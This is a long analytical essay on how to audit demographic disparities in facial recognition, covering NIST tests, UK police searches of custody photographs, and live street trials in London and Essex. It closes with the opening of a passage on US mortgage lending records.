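In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, tested identification by loading 25,000 arrest photographs into Amazon's Rekognition service and searching them for every member of the US Congress. At the default similarity threshold of 80%, the software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members with someone who had been arrested. Eleven of the 28, or 39%, were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.

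The software wrongly matched about 10% of the members of color and 4% of the white members. Members of color made up 39% of the false matches, but because there were only 28 false matches, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 21% to 59%. The test therefore gave fair evidence of a disparity but a poor estimate of its size.

Amazon objected that it recommended a threshold of 99% for police work, and reported no false matches when it repeated the test at that setting with more than 850,000 faces. A larger set of stored faces gives more chances for a false match, so the stricter threshold probably explains the improvement. But 80% was the default setting, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early police customer, later said that it used no threshold. The ACLU's figure reasonably describes the product at its default setting, but it is a poor guide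 to the results a police force would get by following Amazon's advice.

The second objection was that a collection of mugshots may be skewed. The ACLU didn't publish its photographs, so outsiders couldn't check their racial mix. If Black people were overrepresented, Black members of Congress would have had more chances of resembling someone in the set, and could have drawn more false matches even if the software was equally good at telling people apart in every group. To separate the effect of the collection from that of the software, an auditor needs to know how often the software confuses particular pairs of people.

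### How NIST draws its pairs

NIST's basic measure is the *false match rate*, the share of compared pairs of different people whose similarity score reaches the threshold. For the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs were US mugshots, portraits from immigration and visa applications, and pictures taken at border crossings. Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, the researchers used country of birth and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

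False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the application portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women's rates were two to five times men's. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. The rate of failing to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups, usually by a factor below three.

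The groups that the software most often failed to recognize also differed by type of photograph. In mugshots, it failed least often on Black and white people and most often on Asian people and American Indians. In the hurriedly taken border pictures, it generally failed most often on people born in Africa and the Caribbean, which a test on mugshots alone would not have shown. Grother and colleagues didn't use surveillance video or pictures from the internet, so their results don't cover those.

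How the auditor pairs people can matter as much as which people are in the set. Most random pairs differ in sex, age or ancestry, and are easy to tell apart. NIST now divides people into two sexes, five age groups and five regions of birth, which makes 50 groups. If all 50 were the same size, only one random pair in 50 would match on all three. If the software confused only such pairs, its false match rate for random pairs would be a fiftieth of its rate for matched ones. The gap was larger in a US Department of Homeland Security test that Grother and colleagues cite, where pairing people by age, sex and race gave false match rates about 100 times those from random pairing. A false match rate that a vendor reports as one in a million can therefore become one in 10,000 when an impostor resembles the passport's owner in age, sex and race.

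NIST's page of current results, *FRTE Demographics*, uses the matched kind of pair. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then computes each group's rate at that threshold. The single threshold matters because almost all real systems use one. According to Grother and colleagues, most academic studies instead compare failed recognitions at a fixed false positive rate, which hides differences in false positives.

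NIST publishes several ratios for each algorithm, and they can give very different impressions. Take four groups with false match rates of 1, 2, 10 and 100 in a million:

- The worst rate divided by the best is 100.
- The worst rate divided by the ordinary average is 3.5.
- The worst rate divided by the geometric mean (the fourth root of the four rates multiplied together, about 6.7) is 15.

NIST also divides the rates for East African, East Asian and South Asian people by the rate for Eastern Europeans. Because Eastern Europeans generally have the lowest rate, this baseline makes the other groups' ratios about as large as they can be. NIST also divides women's rates by men's, and the rates for people over 65 by the rates for people aged about 20 to 35.

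The worst-to-best ratio produces the most striking headlines. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face comparison software, repeats a figure from the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2025, the best-performing system's false positive rate was 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. That appears to be NIST's ratio for the two most extreme of the 50 groups. It shows that even a leading algorithm's false positive rate can vary widely between groups, but the difference between a typical pair of groups will be much smaller.

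The Security Industry Association, a trade body for vendors, argues in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* that figures such as "100 times greater than baseline" look large only in relative terms, because the algorithms can be highly accurate in absolute terms. This is a fair point about unlocking a phone, which involves one comparison per attempt. But a search compares a face with every stored face, so even a tiny error rate per comparison can add up to a sizable risk of error across millions of faces.

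### The watchlist effect

Testers call the stored faces a gallery or a reference database, and police call them a *watchlist* when cameras scan passers-by for the people on it. Suppose that the watchlist holds *n*₁ images from group 1, *n*₂ from group 2 and so on, and that a person from group *g*, who isn't on it, has a false match rate of *f*(*g*, *h*) with each image from group *h*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false match at all is the product of (1 − *f*(*g*, *h*)) raised to the power *n*ₕ, over all the groups. When the total is small, this gives

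false alert rate for group *g* ≈ sum over groups *h* of *n*ₕ × *f*(*g*, *h*)

Take a watchlist of 10,000 images and software that is equally good with both of two groups. Its false match rate is one in a million for two people from the same group and one in ten million for people from different groups. If 8,000 images are from group A and 2,000 from group B, the rates are:

group A: 8,000 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.82%

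group B: 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 + 8,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.28%

An innocent person from group A is almost three times as likely to set off an alert as one from the other group, because the watchlist holds more people who look like them. When the watchlist has 5,000 images from each group, the false alert rate is 0.55% for both.

The makeup of a watchlist can also hide a real difference in the software. Suppose that the software's false match rate within group B is one in 100,000, ten times the rate within group A. The even watchlist then gives false alert rates of 0.55% for group A and 5.05% for group B, and the 80/20 watchlist gives 0.82% and 2.08%. If only 200 of the 10,000 images are from group B, the rates are 0.98% and 0.30%, and an auditor who looked only at alerts would conclude that the software was harder on group A. A laboratory test with a balanced watchlist describes the software, but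 to predict who will face false alerts, the auditor must also know who is on the watchlist the police will use.

NIST warns that this model doesn't fit every product, because some search algorithms do more than make one comparison after another. In the 2019 study, the false positive rates of several developers' search algorithms barely changed with watchlist size and did not detectably differ between groups. Auditors have to test such algorithms by running actual searches.

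The formula also gives the number of false matches that someone whose picture is on the watchlist can expect. This is the number of people searched for from each group times the false match rate with that group, added up across groups. It matters when police search for an unknown suspect, because a false match may lead an officer to visit the innocent person in the stored picture.

### Searching the UK's custody photographs

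British police make this kind of search with the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million pictures taken of people at police stations. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they search it about 25,000 times a month, usually with a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software, by the German company Cognitec, returns a list of possible matches for a trained operator to examine.

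The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, and published it in December 2025. The laboratory's report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 3,914 searches for people who were not on file and 3,513 for people who were. The faces belonged to 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and the police cadets. The watchlist held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with about 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups. The table shows how often the software found the right person and its false positive rate, which is the share of searches for people not on file that still returned a candidate above the threshold.

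| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | Black rate ÷ white rate | Black rate − white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | undefined | 0 points |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | undefined | 0.6 points |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | about 140 | 5.5 points |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | about 10 | 21 points |
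| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 4.4 | 39 points |

The laboratory's headline figures come from the 0.80 row. It chose that threshold because the groups differ visibly there and because it falls within the range that police might use. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 cuts the ratio from about 140 to 4.4 but widens the gap in percentage points sevenfold. An innocent Black person is far more likely to be wrongly matched to someone on file in the last row, even though the ratio is lowest there.

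The ratio at 0.80 is also based on very little evidence. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of 0.04 points, as would happen if only one of the 168 white volunteers produced any false matches. A second such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. The evidence that the software's error rates differ between the groups is much stronger, because the gap persists at lower thresholds, where false matches are plentiful. The false positive rate also varied by sex. At 0.80, it was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for white women.

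At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the groups differed in how often the software missed people who were on file. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers on file, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones. A miss benefits a guilty person but not a victim who wants the offender caught.

The Home Office hasn't published the threshold police use, so we can't tell directly which row of the table describes police practice. It says in its summary that, at the police setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches and is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances". If the 99% comes from this test, police must be using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At every such threshold in the table, the false positive rates for Black and Asian people were several times the rate for white people, so the circumstances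 don't seem very limited.

Drawing on documents obtained by journalists, Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it heard of the bias only about a week before publication.

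The lost matches were useful only if they were correct, and the two percentages don't show how many were. Suppose the higher threshold worked on police images as 0.90 did in the laboratory, finding 92% of the people on file with no false positives. Then about 15% of the suspects were on file, and roughly 41 of the original 56 percentage points were searches that returned only wrong people. But CCTV stills are usually worse than the laboratory's photographs, and the right person's score tends to fall as image quality does, so the higher threshold may also have removed many correct matches. Police could check by following up a sample of the searches that had a match at the old threshold but none at the new one.

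### From a balanced test to a real database

The laboratory's watchlist differed from the real one in size and make-up. The Police National Database has about 100 times as many images, and most of the people in it are probably white, since white people account for 82% of the arrests in the figures the laboratory used and Black people for 10%. If the database has the same mix, and if false matches grow in proportion to the number of same-group images, a search at a threshold of 0.80 for a suspect who isn't on file would return an average of about 0.1 wrong candidates for a white suspect and 1.7 for a Black suspect. The ratio would be 16, compared with 140 in the test, but wrong candidates would be far more common for both groups than they were in the test. These estimates are rough because the white rate depends on a single white volunteer and because of NIST's warning about the model.

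The National Physical Laboratory adjusted for who the police search for. It took the top candidate from each search for someone not on file, at a threshold of 0.70, and recorded which group the wrongly named person belonged to. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrests, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. It concluded that the mix of people searched for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does.

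That is true of each group's share of the wrong candidates, but it offers only limited reassurance. Black women make up 1% of the arrests but 9% of the wrong candidates, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong candidates. Part of this imbalance arises because the laboratory left the watchlist balanced. Even with no threshold, Black women were 4% of the wrong candidates. A forecast for the real database would need to reweight the stored images as well as the searches.

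Without a threshold, every search returns a full list of candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% for everyone. Grother and colleagues conclude that differences in the algorithm's false positives then don't matter, and that only the human reviewer's accuracy does. The British figures mostly support this. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches, each group supplied between 13% and 20% of the wrong top candidates, compared with the 17% expected if all six groups were equally likely.

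### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and nearly the same watchlist. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981, so at any threshold between them the software made no errors, and error rates could not differ between groups.

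That result is impressive, but it has limits. The laboratory found the safe range from the test's own scores, and new faces may fall outside it. A database of 19 million images offers more chances of a high score for the wrong person, although in 2019 NIST found that some developers' false positive rates, including Idemia's, were nearly independent of watchlist size. Blurred images can lower the right person's score. And because the test included only 60 Black women, a run with no errors can't rule out that up to about 5% of Black women would draw a false match.

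The imperfect settings give better evidence of improvement because they allow the two products to be compared at similar overall error rates. When Idemia's software wrongly returned a candidate in 5% of searches, the rate was 6.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Cognitec's rate for Black people was about 140 times its rate for white people when its overall rate was 2.7%, and still about 10 times when its overall rate was 13.1%. Part of this contrast may be due to the age of the Cognitec software. Cognitec told Biometric Update (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*) that the police were using version 5.5 and that upgrades since then had greatly reduced the bias. The current version is 5.9, so the test shows what police gain by replacing their old software but doesn't compare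 the two companies' latest products.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test promises settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". This promise is weak because the samples were so small that even a large difference could fail to be significant. At the 5% setting, the rates were 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, yet the variation by ethnicity and sex wasn't significant. The promise would be stronger if the Home Office stated the largest difference it would accept.

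### What the inspectors found

Neither test includes the people who review the candidates, although the Home Office relies on them to catch the software's mistakes. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how the searches work in practice, and the inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's account of the report, 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. A possible match may be the wrong person, so the 74% doesn't measure accuracy or error. The figure was 56% before the brief change of threshold in 2024, but a looser threshold, clearer images or a different mix of suspects could each explain the rise.

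Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, reports that the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead, and some acted on a match without enough further inquiry. Users had also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, whereas the laboratory used sharp portraits of volunteers.

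Nobody has measured how often these failures combine to harm someone. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but there is no count of the people officers questioned after a false match.

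## Street trials of face recognition: one system, different verdicts

Police use live facial recognition to search for people as they walk past. Cameras on a van or a lamppost film the crowd, software scores how closely each face matches those on a watchlist, and a score above the threshold sets off an alert. An officer then decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police ran early trials in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and let University of Essex researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray study six of them. They published their findings in July 2019, in *London Met Police Trial of Facial Recognition Tech Report 2*. The researchers could verify eight of the software's 42 matches. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, described the system as "81 per cent inaccurate". The force attacked the findings and preferred to divide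 its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand.

Both figures can be true. If 34 of 42 matches are wrong, then 81% of alerts are wrong, which matters to an officer deciding whether to act on one. The same 34 wrong matches out of, say, 34,000 faces is one in a thousand. That is close to the false positive rate, which matters to a shopper who isn't on the watchlist. The two figures differ so much because hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

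A force can follow national guidance while most of its alerts are wrong. According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the College of Policing suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 in most operations. Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026) reports that Essex Police, a force east of London, had scanned 2,586,230 faces, with 350 correct alerts and four false ones. If false alerts had reached the suggested limit, there would have been about 2,600 of them, and 88% of all alerts would have been wrong, compared with the actual share of about 1%.

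These shares also depend on how an auditor treats matches that nobody has checked. The 81% counts as errors all matches that the researchers couldn't verify, so it may include some correct ones. Essex Police, by contrast, counts an alert as correct unless an operator or an officer finds that it picked out the wrong person. It lists 145 alerts from 16 deployments in 2026, all of them "positive", but only 118 "positive interventions". If only those 118 counted as correct, precision would be 81% instead of 100%.

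### Essex Police tests its software twice

Essex Police began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from Corsight, and has kept the threshold at 55 out of 100 since then. It had earlier said it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to make false positive rates equitable. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that this number came from a test of NEC's software, which the Metropolitan Police uses. Each product has its own scale of scores, so a threshold that is safe for one may not be safe for another.

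The force also relied on a 2022 test by NIST. At a single threshold, Corsight's false match rates were 10 in 10,000 for white men, 7 for Black men, 5 for white women and 11 for Black women. Jennings calls the gap between the highest and lowest rates, 6 in 10,000, a "bias differential". But these rates are per pair of faces, so with a watchlist of 2,000, about the Essex average, a rate of 10 in 10,000 would produce an average of two false matches for every passer-by. In use, the force has recorded about one false alert per 1.3 billion comparisons, so the false match rates in NIST's test were several hundred thousand to more than a million times higher. Groups with similar rates at NIST's threshold may not have similar rates at the stricter one police use.

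The first false alert came in Southend in October 2024, and three more followed between 18 and 26 August 2025. Essex Police blames poor-quality watchlist pictures for all four. Jennings's account supports this for two of them, a pixelated thumbnail and a picture of only 1.9 kilobytes. The third picture was of reasonable quality, and its score of 55.19 barely passed the threshold. The fourth was a large file showing a missing child from the side, and it scored 75.46. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, although the watchlist was about 90 times as large. That watchlist held custody photographs, so the test didn't cover the other kinds of picture that police add when looking for a missing child.

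The force stopped its deployments on 26 August. Jennings cites the false alerts as one reason, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* cites the results of an experiment by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. In February 2025, 188 paid actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford during a real deployment, producing 2,251 observations. At threshold 55, the software identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It identified Black participants significantly more often than others. *Algorithm bias halts Essex police facial recognition trial* (2026) puts the difference at 27% compared with all other ethnicities, while Jennings puts it at about 10 more people in every 100 compared with white participants.

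In Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Bland says that an offender who passes cameras set up in this way is more likely to be identified if they are Black. This result concerns only people on the watchlist, but the article opens by saying that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which a reader could easily take to include innocent passers-by. For a missing person on the watchlist, a higher chance of identification is an advantage.

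Essex Police received the National Physical Laboratory's report three months after the Cambridge one. The laboratory had run Corsight's Apollo 4 software on street recordings from its 2022 test of NEC's product. The recordings showed 401 volunteers, whose faces the laboratory also used to test searches of custody photographs. At threshold 55, the software identified 89% of the volunteers, and the differences between ethnic groups weren't statistically significant.

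| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Walks past the cameras | 2,251 | 3,988 |
| Footage | live, Chelmsford, February 2025 | recorded, four days in London and one in Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
| Identified at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black and white participants | about 10 points apart | 90.8% and 87.6% |
| Difference between ethnic groups | significant | not significant (p = 0.23) |
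| Advice on the threshold | go below 55 | equitable at 55; at 50, depends on the watchlist |

### What could explain the split

The size of the watchlist is an unlikely explanation, because it barely affects whether the right picture scores above the threshold. The quality of the pictures and the footage matters much more. The laboratory photographed each volunteer, facing the camera in even light, on the same day it filmed them in the street, whereas the pictures on police watchlists may be several years old. It also told volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, and all five days were bright and sunny.

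After the false alert in Southend, Essex Police replayed that day's footage with the threshold lowered to 40. The software flagged nine people: the five from the live deployment, including the false alert, and four more who looked like people on the watchlist, although officers couldn't be certain. If those four were right, the live system had found four wanted people and missed four. The numbers are tiny, and the replay would still miss anyone who scored below 40, but the result is closer to Cambridge's 50.7% than to the laboratory's 89%. In the laboratory's recordings, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the share identified only from 89% to 95%.

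This suggests that many correct matches on the street score close to 55, while most in the laboratory's recordings score well above it. The gap between groups would then also differ, even with the same software. If scores follow a normal curve in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points around an identification rate of 50% means that the groups' average scores are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. At the laboratory's higher identification rates, the same difference in scores would produce a gap of only about 4 points. The laboratory found a gap of 3.2 points between Black and white volunteers, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to +7. This is compatible both with no difference and with the roughly 4 points expected from Cambridge's result.

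The laboratory reported that at threshold 40 the software identified 97.4% of Black volunteers and 94.2% of white ones, the same 3.2-point gap as at the higher threshold. The difference between ethnic groups was statistically significant only at 40 (p = 0.043), because individual volunteers' results varied less there. Someone who read only the significance verdicts would conclude that a disparity appears at the lower threshold.

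The result also depends on which groups are compared. The laboratory tested all six combinations of ethnicity and sex at once and got p = 0.15 at threshold 55. But the software identified 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, a gap of about three standard errors. Comparing only those two groups gives a p-value of roughly 0.002. This overstates the evidence because they are the highest and lowest of six groups, and the gap between extremes is usually wide even by chance. Multiplying the p-value by 15, the number of possible pairs, is a cautious correction and still leaves about 0.04. Essex Police acknowledges that both studies found Black men the easiest group to identify.

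Some of the gap the laboratory found may come from differences in conditions between days. The software identified 84% of volunteers on Oxford Street on 7 July and 93% at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, and more Black volunteers came on 28 July than on any other date. If half of the Black volunteers and a quarter of the white ones had come that day, the better conditions alone would have put Black volunteers about 1.5 points ahead, nearly half of the observed gap. Comparing volunteers only with others filmed on the same day would remove this effect.

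The strength of the Cambridge result depends on how consistently the software treated each actor. If the 2,251 observations were independent, the margin of error on a gap between Black participants and everyone else would be about 5 points either way, and a 10-point gap would clearly exceed it. If the software instead identified each actor either every time or never, the experiment would have only 188 independent observations, one per actor, and the margin of error would be about 17 points. The actual margin must be somewhere between these two figures. The laboratory avoided this problem by calculating a rate for each person and then averaging those rates.

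The two teams may also have tested different versions of the software. Corsight made changes in response to the Cambridge results and says these reduced the disparity. Running the old and new versions on the same recordings would show how much difference the changes made.

Essex Police also examined its past deployments and found no disparity in alerts, stops or arrests. Nobody can answer Cambridge's question from those records, because they include only people the software picked out. The force conceded to its ethics advisers that it couldn't determine whom the software had missed, according to the *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) of ecda, an Essex data partnership. At a further discussion, ecda records, the advisers suggested asking the two research teams together why their results differed.

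### False alerts from a handful of people

The laboratory also judged the software equitable in its false alerts at threshold 55. With the full watchlist of 180,000 images, the software produced seven false alerts. It wrongly matched one Black woman on five of her ten walks, and a Black man and an Asian man once each. The false alert rate was 0.83% for Black women, with a standard error of 0.83 points, and zero for white volunteers. The differences weren't significant, and could hardly have been with only three people wrongly matched.

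At threshold 50 there were 21 false alerts, from ten people. Black volunteers accounted for 19 of them and white volunteers for none, and the differences were now significant. The laboratory then applied a second criterion: would the difference matter to the people affected? It took the College of Policing's limit of one in 1,000 as the test, and scaled the rates down to smaller watchlists. For Black women at threshold 50, the results were:

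- With 180,000 images, 2.67%, or about one in 37.
- With 18,000 images, 0.267%, or about one in 375, which fails.
- With 1,800 images, 0.027%, or about one in 3,700, which passes.

So the same software at the same threshold is equitable with the smaller of the two street-sized watchlists but not with the larger. The ratio between the groups' rates doesn't change, because shrinking the watchlist divides every group's rate by the same number. An average rate would also have hidden the failure, since with 18,000 images the rate for all volunteers together was one in 1,900, well within the limit.

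Essex Police asked Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, about changing the threshold. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55. He said that lowering it to 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but that this was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alerts. The 0.23% must refer to the 180,000-image watchlist, because with 18,000 images the entire false alert rate at threshold 50 is only about 0.05%. With the 2,000 images that Essex typically uses, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 faces. Lowering the threshold is therefore a better trade than it sounds, though Black women would probably receive most of the extra false alerts.

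The force's website also mixes up the watchlists. It gives the risk of a false alert as "less than 0.2%" and equates this with fewer than one in 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The 0.2% figure fits the laboratory's result for a watchlist of 180,000 images, while one in 57,000 is its estimate for a watchlist of 1,800.

Pete Fussey had made a similar complaint about the National Physical Laboratory's earlier test, *Equitability study* (2023), which examined NEC's software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a setting of 0.6, the software produced seven false alerts, all involving people from ethnic minorities. The Metropolitan Police said the study supported the claim that its use of the technology was free of bias. Fussey replied that the force's claims "are not substantiated by the facts in that report", according to Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that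 study backs bias-free live facial recognition*.

Those seven alerts are more damaging if more people caused them. About 58% of the volunteers were not white. If seven different people set off the alerts, the chance that none would be white is about 2%, which is fair evidence of a disparity. If only three people did, as in the Corsight test, the chance is about 20%. Neither case shows that bias is absent.

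In the Cambridge study, four of the six false alerts involved Black participants, who made up just under a quarter of the sample. If the alerts were independent, chance alone would produce four or more involving Black participants about 3% of the time. Bland and Verrey wrote that the pattern was "unlikely to be due to chance alone". But each actor walked past repeatedly, and if one person set off several of the alerts, the calculation overstates the evidence. Wilding and Booth describe six people, which would make the calculation sounder. Jennings summarizes the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification, and Essex Police says that neither study found evidence of one. It would be fairer to say that both studies found weak evidence of a disparity in a very rare event.

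### Eight of ten false alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police has the longest record of real use. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments between September 2024 and September 2025 led to 962 arrests. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and wrongly flagged ten people, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers didn't stop four of the ten, and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Eight of the ten were Black. The force said the racial breakdown was "based on a very small sample size" and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant".

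A simple way to test that statement is to treat each false alert as an independent draw from the people scanned. The chance that at least eight of ten false alerts involve Black people then depends on the share of Black people among those scanned.

| Black share of the people scanned | Chance of eight or more in ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (London's population in the 2021 census) | about 4 in a million |
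| 25% | 0.04% |
| 35% | 0.5% |
| 44% | 2.4% |
| 49% | 4.8% |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level unless the crowd was at least 49% Black, or about 44% for a two-sided test. In the 2021 census, no London borough was more than about 27% Black. A small sample makes significance harder to reach, so the sample's size is not a reason to dismiss a significant result. It does make the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97% for the Black share of false alerts.

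To find out whether innocent Black passers-by face a higher risk, an auditor needs the make-up of the crowd that walked past the cameras. The census is an imperfect substitute, because police choose where to put the cameras, and shoppers and commuters may differ from the people who live nearby. Observers could estimate the crowd's make-up by counting a sample of people at each deployment. If a quarter of the three million faces belonged to Black people, their risk was about one in 94,000, twelve times the risk of one in 1.1 million for everyone else, though both are very small.

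To find out whether the software is responsible, the auditor also needs to know the make-up of the watchlist, since people draw more false matches when more of the stored faces resemble theirs. Suppose again that a quarter of the crowd was Black, and that the software confuses only people of the same group, at the same rate in each. For the watchlist alone to explain the London figure, where 45% of false alerts involved Black people, around 70% of the watchlist would have to be Black. An auditor couldn't do this calculation for Essex Police, which doesn't normally record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists.

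A third baseline is everyone the software flagged. If nearly half of all alerts involved Black people, then eight out of ten false alerts involving Black people would not be a significant excess, and the force's statement would be correct. But this comparison measures precision, or whether an alert is less trustworthy when it concerns a Black person. It would leave out the millions of people who walked past without an alert, and critics of the technology are worried about the risk to them.

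Critics of the system also cite figures without giving the makeup of the crowd. Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black. That percentage would be alarming if the crowd was 13.5% Black but unremarkable if it was 80% Black, and it doesn't show how likely an innocent Black Londoner is to be flagged. The rates also don't measure the harm a false alert does. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, was not among the ten. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents, according to South West Londoner. He and Big Brother Watch took the force to court.

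South West Londoner also reports that the force's rate of false alerts fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Like the 81% from 2019, these figures are shares of alerts, the measure the force had once resisted, and they show a large improvement in precision. The 2020 figure is probably imprecise, since it could come from as few as eight alerts, seven of them false. Precision can also rise without any change to the software if the watchlist improves or the system is used where more wanted people pass.

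### Back on the streets

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026, still at a threshold of 55. It had raised the minimum face size its software would accept, both on the watchlist and from the cameras, and Essex Police (2026) now requires quarterly reviews of its stops. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes a company announcement that reports 353,000 faces, 57 arrests and no false matches since the restart.

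A run of 353,000 faces without a false alert is a good record, but it isn't evidence of improvement, because at the old rate of four in 2.59 million such a run would happen more than half the time. The laboratory's figure, scaled to a watchlist of 2,000, implies about 50 false alerts in those 2.59 million faces, but Essex Police recorded four. Much of the difference comes from the one woman who set off five of the laboratory's seven alerts. Some may come from the laboratory's deliberately balanced mix of faces, which has more Black women than an Essex high street is likely to have. The police count could also be too low, because it includes only the errors that somebody noticed.

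The Metropolitan Police has begun mounting cameras on lampposts and other street furniture. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the force plans to bring such cameras to the West End by the end of the year. The pilot produced one arrest for every 2,700 people, compared with one for every 21,600 faces in Essex up to February 2026. The number of arrests depends on how many wanted people are on the watchlist, how many of them walk past, and whether officers catch them, so this difference doesn't mean the London software is eight times better.

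*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. An error rate of one in half a million is excellent for passengers, but it doesn't show that the system helps police, because a camera that never raised an alert would have no false matches.

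## Lending records: which applicants count as comparable

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US mortgage lenders to report each application, including those they deny. Each record gives the applicant's race, sex and income, the size of the loan and the decision, so an auditor can calculate each group's denial rate directly. But a denial rate doesn't show whether lenders treat similar applicants alike, and two audits of these records reached very different conclusions because they defined "similar" differently.

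### What the mortgage records leave out

*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom The Markup, reports that the public file for 2019 holds more than 17 million mortgage applications to more than 5,500 institutions. Lenders had long dismissed studies of this data because it lacked three facts they consider: the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income), the loan-to-value ratio (borrowing as a share of the property's value) and the credit score. The government began publishing the two ratios in 2019. It also collects credit scores but withholds them to protect applicants' privacy.

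Lending records omit some would-be borrowers, because a loan officer may check someone's credit, see a low score and talk them out of applying. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) looked for this by comparing the number of applications in mid-2020 with the number of credit checks that mortgage lenders had run. Black borrowers filed somewhat more applications per person checked than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers somewhat fewer, so the economists found no consistent sign that lenders discourage minorities more. However, their credit-check data covered only people who already had a mortgage, which left out first-time buyers, who may be the easiest to discourage.

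Both audits also left withdrawn applications, which have no clear outcome, out of the denominator. Researchers and advocates told Martinez that some lenders had delayed decisions until applicants gave up, which keeps the official denial rate low.

### Two audits of the same lenders

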